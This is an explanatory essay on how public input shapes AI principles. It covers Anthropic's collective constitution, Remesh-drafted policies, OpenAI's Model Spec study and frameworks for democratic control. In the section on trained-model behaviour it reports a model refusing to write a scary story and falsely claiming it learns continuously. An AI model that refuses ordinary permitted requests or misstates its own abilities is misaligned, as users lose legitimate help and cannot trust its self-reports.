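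### Majority rule, minority protection or an illusion

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal essay first written in 2024, describes this exercise as rule by the majority. It cites as evidence that the majority won on several statements that divided the two groups, including the statement on the common good and one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. Neither was adopted as one of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

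The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on those examples, is that the adopted principles govern the model in every conversation, including those with people who rejected them. On the figures above, up to 18 per cent of participants may not have agreed with a given principle. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to any single list that lacks unanimous support, whichever rule produced it.

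Huang and colleagues wanted the score to protect against a "tyranny of the majority", but it does so only to a limited extent. A minority of less than about a tenth of the participants could not have kept out a statement that everyone else supported, even if all of that minority were in the smaller group and disagreed with the statement. The score also helps minorities only to block statements, not to add them. A principle about accessibility for people with disabilities was included, but it needed broad support from everyone else.

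The exercise in effect used a supermajority rule, with a threshold between 82 and 90 per cent depending on how far the smaller group agreed. This is far stricter than majority rule, and it involved none of the bargaining that is a large part of consensus democracy. Nobody chose the threshold on democratic grounds. It would have been higher if Anthropic's constitution had contained 60 ideas instead of 95.

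Participants mostly agreed with one another, so a plain count of agreement might have produced much the same list as the formula did. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues published the votes and their code, so other researchers can check whether the choice of formula mattered.

A more basic objection is that the agreement may be an illusion. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) studied how Polis's developers talk about the software and argues that they have changed the meaning of "consensus" from something people achieve by talking to a pattern that a computer finds in votes. Polis participants cannot reply to one another, and the software groups people by how they vote, regardless of what the statements mean. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his group gave up on Polis after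 one trial. The statements it identified as consensus had no substantive connection, and he thought that consensus required in-person discussion.

The adopted principles partly support this. Under some of them, the model should choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most acceptable" or is "most worthwhile". People with opposite views can agree to these because each can interpret the words to fit their own view. Other principles are more definite, such as those on self-harm, scams and asking for clarification. Agreement on those seems real, though Huang and colleagues note that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

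### How the trained model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap, which limits how different the models could be. The models scored about equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). Among people who talked to both models, ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Ratings of harm differed, but only just significantly, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model did better.

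The models differed most clearly in a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question contains too little information. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large drop for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The public model's answers matched the opinions of every political group slightly less closely, by two to three percentage points, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. Selecting principles on which both groups agree could plausibly have this effect, since many of those principles are about impartiality.

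A principle with broad support can lead a model to give answers that lack such support. One adopted principle favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused and the other model wrote one. It is unlikely that 85 per cent of participants wanted a chatbot to refuse such a request.

Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. The public model's answer to whether it could learn new things was that it was learning continuously and growing smarter with more data, while the other model's answer was that its knowledge was fixed by its training. Truthfulness also appears several times in the public's list, so the public model apparently followed one popular principle over another and gave a misleading answer. These cases are not typical, because two of the researchers designed their prompts to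 bring out differences, but they show that people may not approve of a model's behaviour even if it scores highly on each principle separately.

### Policies drafted from cross-group agreement

OpenAI funded experiments in public input through a grant programme that began in 2023. One of them, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the Remesh platform to write policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

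In the first stage, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue and answered open questions. The researchers scored each answer by its approval in the group that liked it least, with groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party. GPT-4, a language model, then turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses. To rank the clauses, the software multiplied how strongly the best supporting answer justified each clause by that answer's approval score. A clause with a justification of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.6 scored 0.48.

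The researchers then used their own judgement, rather than the formula, to pick 7 to 15 clauses that they found diverse, coherent and well justified. Experts from their own networks suggested changes, a second public sample commented, and a final sample of 1,000 people voted.

| Policy | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
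| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

Even on vaccines, 87 per cent of Democrats and 72 per cent of Republicans supported the policy. This is better evidence of acceptance than the Anthropic exercise provides, because people voted on the finished document. But nobody tested a policy drafted under a different rule, so the support may not be due to cross-group scoring.

Support for individual clauses ranged from 63 to 95 per cent. The lowest support that could have passed the Anthropic threshold was 82 per cent. Most of the clauses on wars and conflicts had more than that, but none of the 11 medical clauses did. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. A specific clause against helping users to make weapons or kill people had 90 per cent support. But only 64 per cent supported a clause, added by the researchers on doctors' advice, that ranks medical evidence from medical societies' guidelines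 down to individual doctors' opinions. A similar clause on vaccines had 73 per cent. People agree more easily that an AI should be honest than on which sources it should trust. A very high threshold may therefore exclude some of the guidance that a model needs.

Contradictory answers could also both pass a simple majority threshold. In one set of results on vaccines, an estimated 55 per cent of participants agreed that the AI should rely heavily on bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control, and an estimated 55 per cent agreed that it should avoid the topic.

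The researchers acknowledge that their process doesn't handle issues on which no consensus exists but someone must still decide. They also criticise minimum-group approval for ignoring the size of groups and letting the least agreeable one determine the score. As an alternative they propose a weighted average of the groups' approval rates, with these weights:

weight of a group = e^(α × (lowest group's rate − this group's rate)) × (this group's share of the population)^β

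Suppose 90 per cent of a group of 70 people and 50 per cent of a group of 30 approve an answer. With α = 0 and β = 1, the average is the overall approval rate, 0.78. With α = 5 it falls to 0.60, and as α grows it approaches 0.50, the approval rate in the smaller group. Like the averages that Blair and colleagues describe, the formula can range from majority rule to a near-veto for the least favourable group.

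### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The company's Collective Alignment team grew out of the grant programme, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

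Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, rather than writing or voting on principles. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

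OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method's selection rule is closest to majoritarian counting, because a change that pleases many people and displeases a few can raise the average agreement, and the description mentions no extra weight for a group that loses. An average agreement of 80 per cent could conceal a group that disagrees with the Model Spec most of the time.

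Internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It suggested that a model might eventually have several sets of defaults reflecting different values. That would be closer to a proportional solution than anything in the exercise, since each large group could have its own version of the model instead of contributing part of a shared document.

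OpenAI's more recent *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes how the company maintains the document, contains no formula for choosing among public proposals. OpenAI reports that any employee can suggest a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. It also reports that real consensus is often possible once staff write down the trade-offs precisely. Consensus democracy relies on this kind of negotiation, but here the negotiators are employees. Of these exercises, only Anthropic's used a formula to decide which of the public's statements passed.

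### Control after the vote

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework ranks public processes on six levels. At level 0 the organiser decides alone. At level 1 a public process informs the decision, and at level 2 its output takes effect unless the organiser amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. At level 3 the output is binding. At level 4 binding processes start automatically under certain conditions, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how to use them.

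Ovadya and colleagues describe the Anthropic exercise as a move from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword, accept and reject the public's statements, and level 3 if it had also promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 exercise fits level 1 by the same definitions, because internal reviewers could reject any proposal. The choice of selection rule matters less at this level than it would in an election, because the developer can reject the results under any rule.

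Editing alone can change what people agreed to. Participants in the Anthropic exercise proposed that AI should never control humans. Huang and colleagues merged and reworded the proposals, and this one became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This changed an absolute ban into a comparison, so the model must still choose a response when both options break the original rule. The training method required comparisons, and they tried to change as little as possible, but no participant voted on the new wording.

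Lijphart's federal-unitary dimension, which concerns the division of power among separate bodies, helps to describe who controls the principles from then on. Its five variables have approximate counterparts:

| Variable in countries | Counterpart for AI principles | In these exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Federalism | Communities or users set some rules themselves | Anthropic trained one model on one list; OpenAI lets users and businesses change defaults |
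| Second chamber | A differently composed body must also agree | The Remesh researchers consulted experts and a new sample, who had no veto |
| Rigid constitution | Amendments need unusually broad agreement | OpenAI's staff approve changes to the Model Spec |
| Judicial review | An outside body can rule that the developer broke the principles | None |
| Independent central bank | Experts perform one task free of the developer's control | None; the developers tested their own models |

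By these measures the arrangements are close to the unitary end. Lijphart found that this dimension made almost no difference to how well countries were governed, but his finding may not apply here. Voters in all the countries he studied can remove a government at elections, whereas participants in a public-input exercise cannot remove a developer and so have more need of outside checks.

Meta has come closest to judicial review with its Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts and advises on general policy. Ovadya and colleagues put the decisions at level 4 and the advice at level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform its decisions.

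It is harder to involve the public in interpreting principles than in amending them, because a model interprets them in every conversation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares models to judges, who must apply general words to cases that nobody foresaw. A model gives a vague principle whatever meaning its training data suggest, which is hard to predict. The essay describes an alternative from researchers at the University of Washington, who build a collection of decided cases. Experts discuss a request for legal advice and identify facts that would change the right response, such as a person's age. A language model then varies those facts to create new cases, and members of the public judge possible responses. When the essay was written, nobody had trained a model this way.

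OpenAI's study was closer to this method than to voting on principles, since participants judged answers to particular prompts. It still relied on an AI model to interpret the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have interpreted the text differently. The Model Spec now includes examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, much as case law accompanies a written constitution. Members of the public could help decide these examples, which would give them some influence over how the text is interpreted as well as how it is worded.

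### Separate rules for communities and users

Groups that disagree do not always need a common rule, because consociational power-sharing can give each group autonomy over matters that mainly concern its own members. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) applies this idea to AI, drawing on the early modern thinker Johannes Althusius, from whom the idea of consociation comes. Under its proposal, bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils could authorise or refuse algorithmic systems within their own areas, and local governments could decline federal funding with conditions about AI. Individuals could refuse to submit to systems that impose a moral orthodoxy.

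Mei and Broyde write about AI that governments use, for example to allocate benefits or decide immigration claims, and not about the principles of a commercial chatbot. By analogy, a community might choose the principles for a model used in its own schools or clinics. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) hopes that communities will train models suited to their own cultures and needs. A minority too small to get its principles onto a national list could then write its own list.

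The opinion groups in a Polis exercise could not use this remedy, because they have no councils or leaders to act for them. Organised communities could, but they may have dissenters of their own. The proposal also covers only part of what Lijphart meant by consociational power-sharing. It gives communities autonomy and something like a veto, but would not by itself bring them into a coalition to decide questions that affect them all.

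Personal settings extend autonomy to the individual. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the possibility of letting people set the values of the AI they use in daily life. The Model Spec already allows this to a degree. It separates hard rules, which users and businesses cannot change, from defaults, which they can. A user can get a harsher tone or a different point of view, but not help with a bomb. This is more like a central government delegating some powers than a federation, because OpenAI decides which rules are defaults and can change that decision.

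Where users can adjust a model's behaviour through settings, there is less need for a rule to select principles. The principles in Anthropic's public list that favour friendly, creative, convenient or unfrightening responses mostly affect the person using the model. A majority has no strong reason to impose its taste on everyone, and a minority would lose little from a default it could change. Principles about scams, unlawful acts and threats to humanity are different because they protect people outside the conversation. Ovadya and colleagues likewise argue that individuals should make most choices for themselves, and that the case for collective decisions is strongest when a choice has large effects on others who cannot easily avoid them.

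OpenAI's procedure gives the public the least influence over those decisions. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a proposed change to a rule that ranks higher in the Model Spec's order of authority, and the hard rules rank highest. Caution is reasonable because a mistake in a rule about weapons could lead to deaths and participants may lack the relevant knowledge. But this caution means that public input is most likely to change defaults, which users can already change themselves.
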